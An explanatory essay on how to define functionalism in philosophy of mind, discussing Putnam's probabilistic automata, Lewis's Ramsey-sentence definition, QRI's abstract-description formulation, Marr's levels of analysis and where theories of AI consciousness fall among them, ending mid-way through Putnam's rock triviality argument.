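# Defining functionalism by abstract descriptions: why no formulation is yet both rigorous and general

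## What it means to define functionalism by abstract descriptions

Functionalism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what it does in a system, not what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates the view with an admittedly simplistic account, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce worry about the body, a wish for the state to end, and wincing or moaning. If the firing of certain nerve fibres plays this role in humans, then humans are in pain when those fibres fire. But the account does not require nerves, so a silicon-based Martian can also be in pain if something in it plays the same role.

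Philosophers call this feature multiple realisability, meaning that physical states of quite different types can realise the same mental state. A closely related idea, substrate independence, is that a system's material makes no difference to its mind so long as the material supports the right organisation. Both ideas set functionalism against the identity theory, on which each type of mental state is one type of brain state. Hilary Putnam (1975) used the octopus to argue against the identity theory in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967. An identity theorist has to find one physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and molluscs all share when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The same must hold for every other psychological state. A single exception would refute the theory, for instance if mammals and octopuses can both be hungry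 but hunger has a different physical basis in each. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such an exception exists.

"What a state does" is a loose phrase, however. A neuron passes on signals, but it also consumes sugar, warms its surroundings and disturbs the electric field around it, and most functionalists do not mean to count all of that. The Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a group that studies consciousness and rejects functionalism, tries to make the phrase more precise in its wiki by using abstract descriptions. An abstract description, such as a computer program or a circuit diagram, deliberately leaves out some physical facts so that many physical systems can satisfy it. QRI's *Functionalism* defines the view as the claim that such a description fully determines a system's consciousness. QRI adds that it knows of no definition that is both fully rigorous and generally applicable.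 Putnam's paper already centred on abstract descriptions and the difficulty of saying which ones matter.

### Putnam's automata

Putnam took his abstract descriptions from the theory of computation. The simplest kind is a finite-state automaton: an abstract machine with finitely many states and a table that gives the next state, and the output, for each combination of state and input. Ned Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, uses a Coke machine that accepts nickels and dimes. If a Coke costs ten cents, the machine table can look like this:

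| State | Nickel | Dime |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | No output; go to S2 | Coke; stay in S1 |
| S2 | Coke; go to S1 | Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

The table defines S1 as whatever state changes to S2 when the machine receives a nickel and releases a Coke when it receives a dime. S1 could be described as "waiting for ten cents" and S2 as "waiting for five more", but the definitions don't depend on these descriptions. The machine could be built from levers or electronics. Block remarks that its parts could even be scattered all over the world and communicate by radio.

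Applying the table to a physical machine requires an abstraction map, a rule that assigns each physical state of the machine to one state of the abstract description. If the machine works by a lever, the map might assign every lever angle below thirty degrees to S1 and every other angle to S2, ignoring temperature, paint and rust. The machine satisfies the table under a map *m* if, whenever a coin takes it from physical state *p* to physical state *q*, the table has a transition from *m*(*p*) to *m*(*q*) for that coin, with the same output.

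Putnam generalised this picture in two ways. He let the transitions have probabilities, which makes the machine a "probabilistic automaton", and he put sensory inputs and motor outputs where the coins and the Cokes were. He then defined a Description (with a capital letter) as any true statement that a system has distinct states related to one another, and to its inputs and outputs, by the probabilities in a given machine table. The table is the system's functional organisation, in Putnam's words, "relative to that Description". The qualification is there because one physical system can realise many automata at once. With these terms he proposed, as an empirical hypothesis, that being in pain is a functional state of a whole organism. The hypothesis has four parts:

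1. All organisms that can feel pain are probabilistic automata.
2. Each of them has at least one Description of a certain kind, and being capable of pain consists in having functional organisation of an appropriate kind.
3. None of them divides into parts that have Descriptions of that kind on their own.
4. For each Description of that kind there is a special set of sensory inputs, and an organism with that Description is in pain exactly when it receives an input from the set.

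The clause about parts keeps a swarm of bees from counting as a single subject of pain. The clause about being an automaton excludes nothing, as Putnam pointed out, because everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description. The hypothesis therefore depends on which Descriptions count as being "of a certain kind". Putnam suggested that the organism should have something like a preference ordering, be able to learn from experience, and have sensors for damage whose signals rank low in its preferences. He conceded that these conditions would become precise only once psychologists had found a "normal form", a standard format for the psychological description of any organism, and he did not have one to offer. Without some such restriction, the hypothesis has little content. As Gualtiero Piccinini observes in *The Mind as Neural Software?*, if mental states are computational merely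 because everything is computational at some level, then we learn nothing specific about the mind from computational functionalism.

More recent notation does not close this gap. In *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, Johannes Kleiner (2024) writes *C*(*S*) for the set of computations that a system *S* can carry out. He reads Putnam's second condition as saying that there is a single computation *c*\* that belongs to *C*(*S*) for every system *S* capable of feeling pain. Kleiner leaves open what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation, so that the formula will fit any account of implementation. The formula is also stronger than Putnam's condition. Putnam asked only that each creature have some Description of the right kind, so an octopus and a human being can have different tables, whereas Kleiner's formula requires them to share *c*\*. The two conditions agree only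 given a rule for when different tables count as the same computation, and neither author supplies one.

### Mental states by causal role

Most functionalists no longer identify mental states with the states of a machine table. A table state is the total state of a system at a moment, whereas a person can be in pain, want coffee and expect rain at once. The usual definition therefore defines each mental state separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain "depends not on its internal constitution, but solely on its function". A state's function consists of its causal relations to sensory stimulation, behaviour and other mental states.

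Mentioning other mental states in a definition looks circular. If pain is defined partly as causing a desire for relief, desire must be explained in terms of belief, and belief in terms of desire. David Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, removed the circle with a technique that goes back to the logician Frank Ramsey. Lewis imagines a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, that Y set a bomb in the attic, and so on. The listeners have never heard the names X, Y and Z, but they understand them because the story describes three roles in words they already know, and the names refer to whichever three people fill those roles.

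Common-sense psychology can serve as the detective's story. Collect the platitudes about how stimuli, mental states and movements cause one another, and join them into one long sentence *T*. Replace the mental terms *t*₁ … *t*ₙ throughout with variables *x*₁ … *x*ₙ. Only old vocabulary now remains: words for stimuli, for movements and for causal relations. Prefixing "there exist" gives the Ramsey sentence, ∃*x T*[*x*], which is true if some *n* states stand in the required relations. Lewis's definition adds a requirement of uniqueness:

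*t* = the one *n*-tuple *x* such that *T*[*x*].

If no set of states satisfies *T*, or if two different sets do so equally well, the mental terms name nothing.

Block gives a toy example of a theory with only three claims: pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes wrinkled brows. On this theory, a person has pain if and only if there are states *x*₁ and *x*₂ such that pin pricks cause *x*₁, *x*₁ causes both *x*₂ and loud noises, *x*₂ causes wrinkled brows, and the person has *x*₁. The right-hand side contains no mental words, and it defines worry instead if the last condition is that the person has *x*₂. The states are connected to the outside world only through the pin pricks, noises and brows. The word "causes" matters because if the formula required only that the states stand in some relation or other, almost any collection with enough members would satisfy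 it.

### QRI's complaints and its replacement

QRI has two complaints against the role definition. The first is that the definition applies to a pain or a belief within a larger system, so one must already know which parts of the system are the mental states. QRI argues that applying the definition to the whole system would not help, because only the inputs and outputs would then matter and functionalism would reduce to behaviourism, the doctrine that mental states are dispositions to behave.

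Lewis's method answers much of this. We don't have to pick out the pains in advance, just as the detective's audience doesn't have to know who X is. We write down the theory and look for states that fit it. A definition for whole systems can also take account of what goes on inside them. Putnam's machine table describes an entire organism, including internal states that need not show in behaviour. For example, if we added a third state to the Coke machine that duplicates S1, and the machine alternated between the two, customers would notice no difference. A functionalist could still count the difference between the two tables as important, but a behaviourist could not.

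Part of the complaint survives, though. "There exist states such that …" presupposes a set of candidate states, which the Ramsey sentence does not specify. If any set of microscopic conditions counts as a state, however scattered and arbitrary, many different *n*-tuples may satisfy *T*, in which case "pain" would name nothing by Lewis's own uniqueness requirement. If only reasonably natural states count, we still have to say which those are, and that is the problem of the abstraction map again. The definition must also specify the system's boundary. Lewis's platitudes concern what happens when "someone" receives stimuli and makes movements, so they take a person's skin and limbs as given. This hides a choice about how to describe inputs and outputs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. If they are events in particular sensory receptors and motor neurons, creatures with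 other nervous systems cannot share our beliefs, however similar their behaviour. If they are described more abstractly, the definition may include things that clearly have no mind, such as the economy of Bolivia, Block's stock example. Whether any specification avoids both results is an open question.

QRI also objects that changing what a part is made of will hardly ever have exactly zero physical effect on the rest of the system, and the role definition has no threshold below which such effects cease to matter. If a transistor in a processor is replaced with a different model that does the same job, currents elsewhere will shift slightly, although every bit keeps its value. Functionalists have not had much of an answer to this. Lewis allows for small errors in a theory. If the detective says the bomb was set at 11:17 when it was really set at 11:37, X, Y and Z still name the people who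 come nearest to fitting the story, provided they come near enough. But he says only that the notion of a near-realisation is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, makes the same observation as QRI without sharing its hostility. No two materials respond alike to every perturbation, so functionalists need to constrain which stimuli and behaviours count as relevantly different, and they tend not to give specifics.

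QRI therefore prefers abstract descriptions. Let *D*(*S*) be the abstract description of a system *S*. Functionalism is then the claim that if *D*(*S*) = *D*(*S*′), then *S* and *S*′ have the same consciousness. The new transistor changes the physics but not *D*, because grouping voltages into zeros and ones removes the small differences. QRI regards the role definition as a special case. Identifying the relevant parts and setting a threshold for change would produce an abstract description that includes what the parts do and omits what is inside them.

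The gain is real, but it comes from moving the threshold into *D*. If *D* includes every particle, nearly every physicalist will accept the claim, and it no longer expresses functionalism. QRI itself points out that without some rounding of causal effects, adding a single electron changes an object's function, and the claim that function determines consciousness becomes the claim that physical structure does. If *D* includes only inputs and outputs, the claim is behaviourism. Functionalism lies somewhere between. To show where, QRI gives an example, the algorithmic description in David Marr's three-level scheme for explaining information processing, but no rule.

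QRI admits that no formulation is yet both "fully rigorous" and "generally applicable", but it does not spell out what those terms require. Here, a definition is rigorous if whoever applies it to a system can reach an answer without making a discretionary choice, and general if it can be applied to any physical system, including a brain. An engineer's manual for a processor is close to rigorous because the manufacturer has specified which voltages stand for which bits, but no such manual exists for a brain. The description "responds in broadly humanlike ways, by roughly similar mechanisms" can be applied to any system but is not rigorous.

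QRI opposes functionalism and so has some interest in making it look ill-defined. Its admission that it knows of no adequate definition also does not show that none is possible. Still, the writings of Putnam and Lewis support QRI's assessment. Putnam was advocating functionalism when he wrote that his conditions lacked a normal form, and Lewis was defending his own account when he left near-realisation unanalysed.

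### Who needs an exact definition

How much the lack of a definition matters depends on what one takes consciousness to be. A realist, in QRI's sense, regards consciousness as conceptually distinct from the biological process underneath it, so it is a further question whether a given process comes with experience. For a realist, functionalism is therefore a substantive postulate about which systems have which experiences. Suppose a robot has the right organisation under one way of grouping its voltages but lacks it under another that is just as good. The realist will insist that whether the robot feels pain cannot depend on which grouping an observer chooses. Yet the robot's organisation would be what QRI calls frame-dependent, because it holds only relative to labels, boundaries or a scale that the robot itself does not determine.

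QRI uses "illusionist" for someone who treats "consciousness" as a name for the observable computational process in the brain. Functionalism is then nearly true by definition, and unclear cases are no more of a problem than they are for words like "bald". QRI accepts that its objections about frame-dependence and the lack of natural boundaries don't work against this kind of functionalism.

But the division between realists and illusionists is a little too coarse. The demand for an exact definition comes from two separate assumptions. The first is that no describer's choice can make a system conscious, and the second is that consciousness has no borderline cases. A philosopher could keep the first and give up the second. She could then accept a definition that gave the answer "indeterminate" for some snails, provided that everyone who applied it to the same snail got the same answer. Putnam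 may have been content with even less precision. He expected hunger and thirst to have similar transition probabilities across species only "within wide and ill defined limits", and he didn't think this was an objection to an empirical hypothesis.

### Functionalism without computation

Functionalism need not be a theory about computation, although the examples so far involve machine tables and bits. Schwitzgebel separates three views that are often called functionalism. Bare functionalism holds only that mental states are whatever stands in the right causal relations to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states. Computational functionalism adds that the right computational structure is enough for consciousness. Digital computational functionalism adds that the computation is digital, which excludes analog computation and other nondigital forms that the brain may use.

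Bare and computational functionalism differ in how they treat a system's inputs and outputs. Critics of computational theories often point out that a simulated oven cooks no turkey. A bare functionalist can agree, and can include the actual cooking in the definition of an oven. Poison is, roughly, something that tends to sicken or kill those who swallow it, so a substance without that tendency is not poison. Schwitzgebel suggests that one may similarly hold that a state with no tendency to produce actual screams, protests and avoidance is not pain. A computational functionalist drops this requirement and accepts any inputs and outputs that stand in the right abstract relations. Piccinini draws the same distinction. He takes functionalism to be the view that the mind is the functional organisation of the brain, and computationalism to be the view that this organisation is computational, and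 he argues that one can hold either without the other.

QRI's definition covers all three views if "abstract description" is read broadly enough. A description that mentions tissue damage and screaming, but specifies only the causal pattern of what lies between them, is still abstract, since many materials could satisfy it, though not all. Schwitzgebel notes that plaster of Paris, for example, probably cannot support the causal complexity of humanlike behaviour in any arrangement. Some of the views are harder to make rigorous than others. Concrete inputs and outputs fix part of the abstraction map from the start, as the coins and Cokes do for the vending machine. A computational functionalist may relabel inputs and outputs as freely as internal states, which makes the view more vulnerable to the triviality arguments, according to which almost any object carries out almost any computation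 under a suitable map.

### The choices a definition has to fix

A complete definition of functionalism would have to settle at least six matters, and each of them already arises for the Coke machine.

- The abstraction map. Grouping the machine's physical states by the angle of a lever seems reasonable and grouping them by the arrangement of dust on the casing does not, but a definition needs a rule that admits the one and excludes the other.
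- The test for sameness of two descriptions. A table with a duplicate of S1 yields the same Cokes for the same coins. Either it gives the machine a different functional organisation or it does not.
- The interface, meaning the chosen inputs, outputs and permitted interventions. A kick also affects the machine, and the hum of its motor also leaves it.
- The place of counterfactual structure, that is, of what the system would do under conditions that never occur. Block points out that a system satisfies a machine table only if all the conditionals in the table are true of it, and these include the ones for coins that nobody inserts. QRI expects trouble for a theory of consciousness whether or not such unused possibilities count.
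- The grain, or level of detail in space, time and state. One can follow the machine sale by sale or millisecond by millisecond, and the tables will differ.
- The tolerance for error. A real machine jams now and then, and its table has no entry for a jam.

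## Marr's three levels and the claim that the algorithm fixes consciousness

According to QRI's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, functionalism holds that consciousness "lives on the algorithmic level". This level comes from a scheme that David Marr devised at MIT in the 1970s to explain how a brain turns light on the retina into a representation of a scene, not to determine which systems are conscious. He argued that understanding the neurons that do this also requires knowing what they achieve and by what procedure.

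*From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) introduced the scheme with four "nearly independent" levels for describing the central nervous system: the nature of a computation, the algorithm that implements it, the commitment of that algorithm to particular mechanisms, and the realisation of those mechanisms in hardware. Marr repeated the list in an August 1976 working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*. The three levels in his book *Vision* (1982) became standard. As OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, summarises them, the computational level specifies what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level specifies the representations and the procedure it uses, and the implementational level specifies how physical hardware carries the procedure out.

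### Sorting four numbers

QRI illustrates the levels with selection sort, a simple procedure for putting a list in order. Suppose a railway station's departure board receives the minutes until each of the next four trains leaves, in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, and has to show the soonest train first.

At the computational level, the board takes a list of numbers and returns the same numbers in ascending order. This description doesn't specify how the board sorts them.

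At the algorithmic level, the board runs selection sort. It finds the smallest number in the unsorted part of the list, swaps it into the first unsorted place, and repeats with the rest.

| Pass | List before | Smallest unsorted number | List after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 1 | 1, 3, 4, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The passes take three, two and one comparisons, six in all. Insertion sort instead takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those it has already sorted. Starting from 3, 1, 4, 2, it also reaches 1, 3, 4, 2 after one step, but its next step leaves the list unchanged, and it finishes after five comparisons. Both algorithms fit the same computational description.

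At the implementational level, a full description of the board would cover every particle in its circuits. Nobody could write that out, and QRI remarks that the most efficient "description" would be the physical system itself. A mechanical sorter or a person with numbered cards could also implement selection sort, although people are more likely to do something like insertion sort. The extra level in the 1976 scheme would cover decisions an engineer can make before choosing the transistors, such as keeping the list in four memory cells and comparing two cells at a time.

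### What is computed, and why

QRI considers the name "computational level" misleading, because a computation normally includes algorithmic details, and suggests "input/output level" instead. The new name is clearer, but it omits half of what Marr meant. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, point out that he wanted this level to specify "what the device does and why", and that most commentators have dealt only with the "what". The "why" concerns the system's surroundings. In Marr's theory of edge detection, for example, the early visual system computes second derivatives of the retinal image and looks for the places where they cross zero. These places correspond to sharp changes in reflected light, which often occur along the edges of objects. This fact about the world explains why the visual system computes derivatives rather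 than some other function.

Bechtel and Shagrir add an example from eye movement. A network in the brainstem, known as the neural integrator, receives signals that encode the velocity *v* of the eye and produces signals that encode its position *E*. The "what" is mathematical integration:

*E*(*t*) = *E*(0) + ∫₀ᵗ *v*(τ) dτ

The "why" is that the same equation describes the eye, whose change of position is the integral of its velocity. The network works because it mirrors this relation in the eye it controls. Theorists also used the relation to identify the function. Recordings had shown that the network converts velocity pulses into position codes, so they inferred that it must be integrating.

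Marr's question of why a system computes what it does also applies to the departure board, which sorts numbers so that their order matches the order in which the trains leave. If someone moved the board to a school and fed it exam marks, it would have the same inputs and outputs and run the same algorithm, but the reason for sorting would be different.

Bechtel and Shagrir list several rival interpretations of Marr, including Frances Egan's, which associates the computational level mainly with the mathematical function that the system computes. This narrower reading is close to QRI's, and it is useful because it makes the three levels nest. QRI says that every description in the scheme entails the more abstract ones, which is plausible if the top level contains only inputs and outputs. The principle fails if the top level includes the "why", because we could not determine from even a complete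 physical description of the board whether it was showing trains or exam marks.

### The levels as maps

With the narrower reading in place, it's possible to write the levels as abstraction maps. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, do this in a long report on how to assess whether AI systems are conscious. In slightly simplified notation, let *P* be the set of physical states, *A* the set of algorithmic states and *F* the set of input-output functions. There are then two maps:

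*g*: *P* → *A*  and  *h*: *A* → *F*

Both maps are many-to-one. For the departure board, *g* discards the temperature of the circuits and the exact voltage in each memory cell, and returns something like "the list is 1, 3, 4, 2; this is the second pass; the smallest number so far is in the second place". The map *h* then discards this intermediate state and returns the sorting function. Multiple realisability here is the fact that *g* sends many physical states to one algorithmic state, so it needs no separate argument.

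After one step, selection sort and insertion sort have both produced the list 1, 3, 4, 2, so the list alone does not determine which algorithm is running. For *h* to return the right function, an algorithmic state has to include the procedure as well as the data.

Running time causes a similar difficulty. QRI suggests that a system's input-output description may include its running time in seconds, because an outsider can observe it. But a fast processor and a slow one can run the same selection sort, so the algorithm does not determine the running time, and *h* would no longer be a function. To keep *h* a function, one must either leave seconds out of the top level or add them to the middle one.

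Now let *c*(*s*) be the consciousness of a system in physical state *s*. Functionalism says that consciousness depends on the physical state only through *g*. In other words, there is some function *f* such that, for every *s*,

*c*(*s*) = *f*(*g*(*s*))

Equivalently, if *g*(*s*) = *g*(*s*′), then *c*(*s*) = *c*(*s*′). This is the definition from the previous section with *g* in place of *D*. Behaviourism makes the stronger claim that *c*(*s*) = *k*(*h*(*g*(*s*))) for some function *k*, so consciousness depends on the algorithm only through its inputs and outputs.

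Anyone who accepts the behaviourist formula must also accept the functionalist one, because applying *h* and then *k* to *g*(*s*) gives a function of *g*(*s*). A functionalist who wants to disagree with behaviourists must therefore add that the input-output level is not sufficient. QRI tries to capture this in what it calls the "precise version" of the claim, according to which the algorithmic level is the lowest level sufficient to determine a system's consciousness in every case. It then explains that the physical description is also sufficient, since it entails the algorithmic one. But the physical level is below the algorithmic level, so if it is sufficient, the algorithmic level is not the lowest that is. To match the explanation, the claim should be that the algorithmic level is the highest, or most abstract, sufficient level. Chandaria and colleagues do define the critical level for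 consciousness this way, as the coarsest level that still retains the structure relevant to consciousness.

The corrected version is informative only if we already have a list of levels to choose from. If we allowed every possible way of grouping physical states, the coarsest grouping that determines consciousness would put two states together exactly when the experience is the same in both. That grouping exists whether or not functionalism is true, so it is uninformative to say that consciousness depends on it. Functionalism makes a substantive claim only if *g* is restricted to groupings that count as algorithmic.

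Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge that coarse-graining (describing a system at a lower resolution) favours no particular set of levels, and that the mathematics allows ten levels or a hundred. They include a level in their own list if a serious theory locates consciousness there and the next coarser level cannot express the properties the theory appeals to. That test is reasonable for organising theories, but it gives no method for finding *g* for a given physical system.

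### Sorting theories and objections by level

Marr's scheme works well for organising theories. For example, a departure board could contain only a lookup table, with one row for each of the 24 possible orders of the numbers 1 to 4. Given the input 3, 1, 4, 2, the board would find that row and display the answer stored next to it, without comparing one train's time with another's. Its inputs and outputs would be the same as those of the board that runs selection sort. QRI notes that anyone who places consciousness at the input-output level has to accept that a system consisting only of a lookup table can be conscious. A functionalist at the algorithmic level can deny this, because the table and the sorting procedure are different algorithms.

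Chandaria and colleagues put behaviourism at the input-output level. Their algorithmic level includes global workspace theory, on a computational reading, which holds that information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They put QRI's own position at the physical level, along with biological naturalism, John Searle's view that consciousness depends on the brain's specific causal powers.

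Classifying views in this way can show where an argument begs the question. Searle concluded that a simulated brain would not be conscious, just as a simulated hurricane makes nothing wet. Chandaria and colleagues reply that a simulated calculator really does calculate. A simulated departure board would likewise put the trains in the right order. Rain depends on physical details that the simulation leaves out, whereas sorting does not. Searle assumes that consciousness is like rain in this respect, and a functionalist assumes that it is like sorting.

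These classifications differ on where functionalism belongs. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) find two versions of computational functionalism in the literature. One is a claim about input-output functions, which they trace to Alan Turing's proposal that passing a conversational test is enough for intelligence. The other is a claim about algorithms, which they attribute to David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini, among others. They treat the choice of algorithm as a refinement of computational functionalism.

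Their main purpose is to classify 14 objections to the idea that a digital computer could be conscious. They sort the objections by Marr's levels and by force. Degree 1 objections challenge computational functionalism but leave open whether digital systems could be conscious. Degree 2 objections are that digital consciousness faces serious practical obstacles, and degree 3 objections are that it is impossible.

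| Level | Objections, with degree of force |
|---|---|
| Input and output | Non-computability, because of Gödel's theorem (3) or chaotic dynamics (3); intractability (2) |
| Algorithm | Hardware architecture (1); physical time (1); need for analog processing (3); unclear notion of representation (2) |
| Physical structure | Triviality and counterfactuals (1); causal structure (3); dividing a computer into two (3); electromagnetic fields (3); biological complexity (2); biology as fundamental (1); quantum properties (1) |

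The two scales are independent, which is useful because people often confuse the questions that the scales address. A computational functionalist who thinks the relevant computations are essentially analog must deny that a digital computer could be conscious. Someone who rejects computational functionalism could still think that digital computers with suitable hardware are conscious.

Campero and colleagues' classification also separates claims that share a name. "Enactivism", which ties the mind to an organism's interaction with its environment, can mean that consciousness involves a coupling with the environment that no computer could calculate (the input-output level). It can also mean that consciousness requires analog computation (the algorithmic level) or the complexity of living tissue (the physical level).

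Some objections are borderline. An algorithm specifies the order of steps but not how long they take, so one can ask what would happen to an experience if someone paused the computation halfway through and resumed it a thousand years later. Campero and colleagues say that a functionalist who makes timing matter violates the letter of some definitions of computational functionalism but not its spirit. In terms of the maps, she wants a finer *g* that records durations. Marr's scheme does not settle whether the result is still an algorithmic description, because that depends on what "algorithm" means.

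Chandaria and colleagues consider three levels too few, mainly because the physical level ends up containing theories with little in common. They split that level into three: the causal structure of a system's physical parts, how the organism keeps itself alive, and the coupling of organism and environment. With the behavioural and algorithmic levels above these, the scheme has five levels. Marr brought in the environment at the most abstract level, to explain why a computation suited its task, whereas the five-level scheme includes it at the most detailed level, as part of the physical system on which consciousness may depend.

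On this scheme there are at least five varieties of functionalism, one for each level, and the claim that the algorithm fixes consciousness is only one of them. A theory that requires a system to regulate its own metabolism is still functionalist if it allows any material that can do the regulating. The scheme treats theories that require a particular material or mechanism, such as electromagnetic fields, as restrictions on what may play a given role, not as a separate level.

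The choice of level can make a large difference. Chandaria and colleagues applied a statistical model based on their scheme to current language models and got probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they interpreted the evidence and how much credence they gave each level. They present these figures to show how sensitive the result is to assumptions, not as estimates.

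### The disputed case of integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) is harder to place. According to IIT, a system's experience corresponds to the way its parts constrain one another's past and future states. Φ (phi) measures how much of this causal structure is lost when the system is split into parts in the least damaging way. QRI gives IIT as an example of a theory that puts consciousness at the algorithmic level, noting that IIT's formulas apply to a system at any scale and that a further rule selects the relevant one. Campero and colleagues place IIT at the physical level and report that some of its proponents consider it incompatible with computational functionalism. Chandaria and colleagues agree that it is not a computational functionalist theory, but call it functionalist in a wider sense.

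One network of four on-off units has a Φ of 391.25 in IIT's units, while a computer of 117 units that reproduces the network's outputs has a Φ of less than 6. This example is often used to separate IIT from functionalism, but Chandaria and colleagues, who describe it, point out that the two systems have different algorithmic structures. The example therefore shows that inputs and outputs do not determine Φ, and leaves open whether the algorithm does.

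Campero and colleagues reproduce a more telling example from the literature on IIT. Three systems each contain three on-off units, and each produces an output after counting eight inputs. All three have the same state-transition diagram, a cycle of eight states in which each input moves the system to the next state. They differ only in how the units act on one another. Φ is high in the first system and lower in the second, while the third, by IIT's standards, splits into two smaller wholes.

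Who is right about IIT depends on which details *g* preserves. If an algorithmic description is a table of states and transitions, like the one for Putnam's automata, then *g* assigns the same description to all three systems. IIT gives them different values of Φ, so the algorithm cannot fix consciousness on IIT. If the description also records which unit acts on which, the three systems have different descriptions, and a theory that depends on those differences could still be algorithmic. The description would also still be abstract, since it doesn't specify what the units are made of. Chandaria and colleagues accept that, on IIT, a silicon chip with the same causal structure as a network of neurons would have the same consciousness.

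QRI's classification therefore makes sense if "algorithmic" means "more abstract than physics but more detailed than behaviour". Most computational functionalists also require the algorithm to be portable, so that running the right program on an ordinary processor is enough for consciousness. Under IIT, it is not enough. Campero and colleagues explain that the parts of a simulated network affect one another only through the processor running the simulation, so Φ stays low however abstractly one describes the computer. Chandaria and colleagues construct a variant of IIT under which the right program is enough, by applying Φ to the organisation of the abstract machine rather than to the hardware. This variant is a different theory from IIT, and it is algorithmic in both senses.

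### Explaining a system whose task is known

The dispute over IIT would not have troubled Marr, because his levels were meant to help explain systems whose task is already known. A vision scientist knows that the system sees, and an engineer knows that the departure board is supposed to put trains in order. They can then ask which function accomplishes the task, which algorithm computes that function and what hardware runs the algorithm. The levels do not include a method for extracting an algorithm from an arbitrary physical object.

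Unless we know a system's task, we can't be sure even which function it computes. Bechtel and Shagrir discuss a pocket calculator with unfamiliar symbols on its keys. Knowing that it adds makes its algorithm easier to work out, but we first have to discover that it adds rather than computing some other function. Marr's answer was to look for clues in the environment, as the theorists of the neural integrator did. Bechtel and Shagrir think he was too optimistic, because the relevant facts about the environment are often not apparent.

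Suppose we read each numeral *n* on the departure board as standing for 5 − *n*. The input 3, 1, 4, 2 then means 2, 4, 1, 3, and the output 1, 2, 3, 4 means 4, 3, 2, 1. Under this reading, the same physical process sorts in descending order by repeatedly searching for the largest number. We reject the reading because the numeral "1" appears when a train leaves in one minute. A functionalist could likewise use the environment to settle what a brain computes. But the brain's algorithmic state would then depend partly on things outside the brain, and *s* in the formula would have to be a state of the brain and its surroundings together.

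She could reply that both readings describe one structure under different names, and that only the structure matters. This deals with the numerals, but it doesn't settle where one step ends and the next begins, or whether the steps of the board's algorithm are passes through the list, single comparisons or the processor's instructions. QRI accuses the usual account of the algorithmic level of "a rhetorical sleight of hand" on this point. In its view, there is no fact of the matter about what a process's computational steps are, and we overlook this because digital computers have a fixed set of elementary operations that suggests a natural answer. A physical system doesn't come with labelled outputs either. QRI argues that any part of it, after any amount of time, can count as an output if another system uses that part's state.

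These examples show that Marr's scheme does not pick out a unique algorithm. They don't establish that there is "no fact of the matter", because some further principle might pick one out. But the criticism is fair against anyone who treats "the algorithmic level" as if it already supplied such a principle.

Having several algorithmic descriptions of one system is not a problem when the aim is explanation. Bechtel and Shagrir describe a pattern in which two components inhibit each other. Biologists often find it in the networks that regulate genes, where it can act as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal has dropped well below that strength. The pattern explains the switching whatever the two components are, and biologists can use it without claiming that it is the only correct description of the cell. According to OECS, philosophers who favour mechanistic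 explanation go further and regard levels as different simplifications of a single model of the mechanism, not as independent layers. The number of levels is also open to revision. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, proposed an updated version to reflect thirty years of change in computing and neuroscience.

The formula *c*(*s*) = *f*(*g*(*s*)) is stricter, at least for a realist, who faces the same conflict between equally good maps as in the case of the robot. Choosing the algorithmic level does not remove the conflict, because the question of grain comes up again within each level, as Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. For example, two people may agree that consciousness depends on the algorithm and the algorithm must include a global workspace, but disagree about whether the workspace must have limited capacity, as the human one does.

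Approximation raises the same problem. OECS reports an open debate about whether an algorithm must compute its function exactly or only approximately, and notes that physical limits on precision raise a similar question about hardware and algorithms. A psychologist can use an approximate model of memory, but *g* has to assign an algorithmic state to every physical state, including those in which a neuron misfires and the brain fits the algorithm only roughly.

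## Matching physical states to abstract states

The map *g* assigns an algorithmic state to every physical state of a system. To judge a proposed *g*, we need to know what it takes for a physical system to carry out an algorithm, which philosophers call implementing it. The simplest theory of implementation, the simple mapping account, generalises the condition that the Coke machine met. On this account, a system implements an automaton over some period if some map *f* turns each of the system's physical transitions during that period into a transition in the automaton's table.

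The account requires only that some map exist. It doesn't restrict which physical states the map may group together, and it considers only the transitions that occur during the period. This seems harmless for a vending machine, because nobody would think of using a map other than the obvious one. But Schweizer observes in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* (2019) that the arguments for triviality rely on this account, and that defenders of computational theories of mind usually respond by adding constraints to it.

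### Putnam's rock

Putnam founded functionalism but argued against it in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. He claimed to prove that every ordinary open system, meaning one that outside influences can affect, implements every finite automaton. Chalmers reconstructs the proof and then criticises it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton without inputs that alternates between two states, A and B. A maximal state of the rock specifies every detail of its physical make-up. Let *s*₁ be the set of maximal states that the rock passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, *s*₂ the set for the next minute, and so on.

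| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | *s*₄ | *s*₅ | *s*₆ | *s*₇ |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

Now define two larger physical states:

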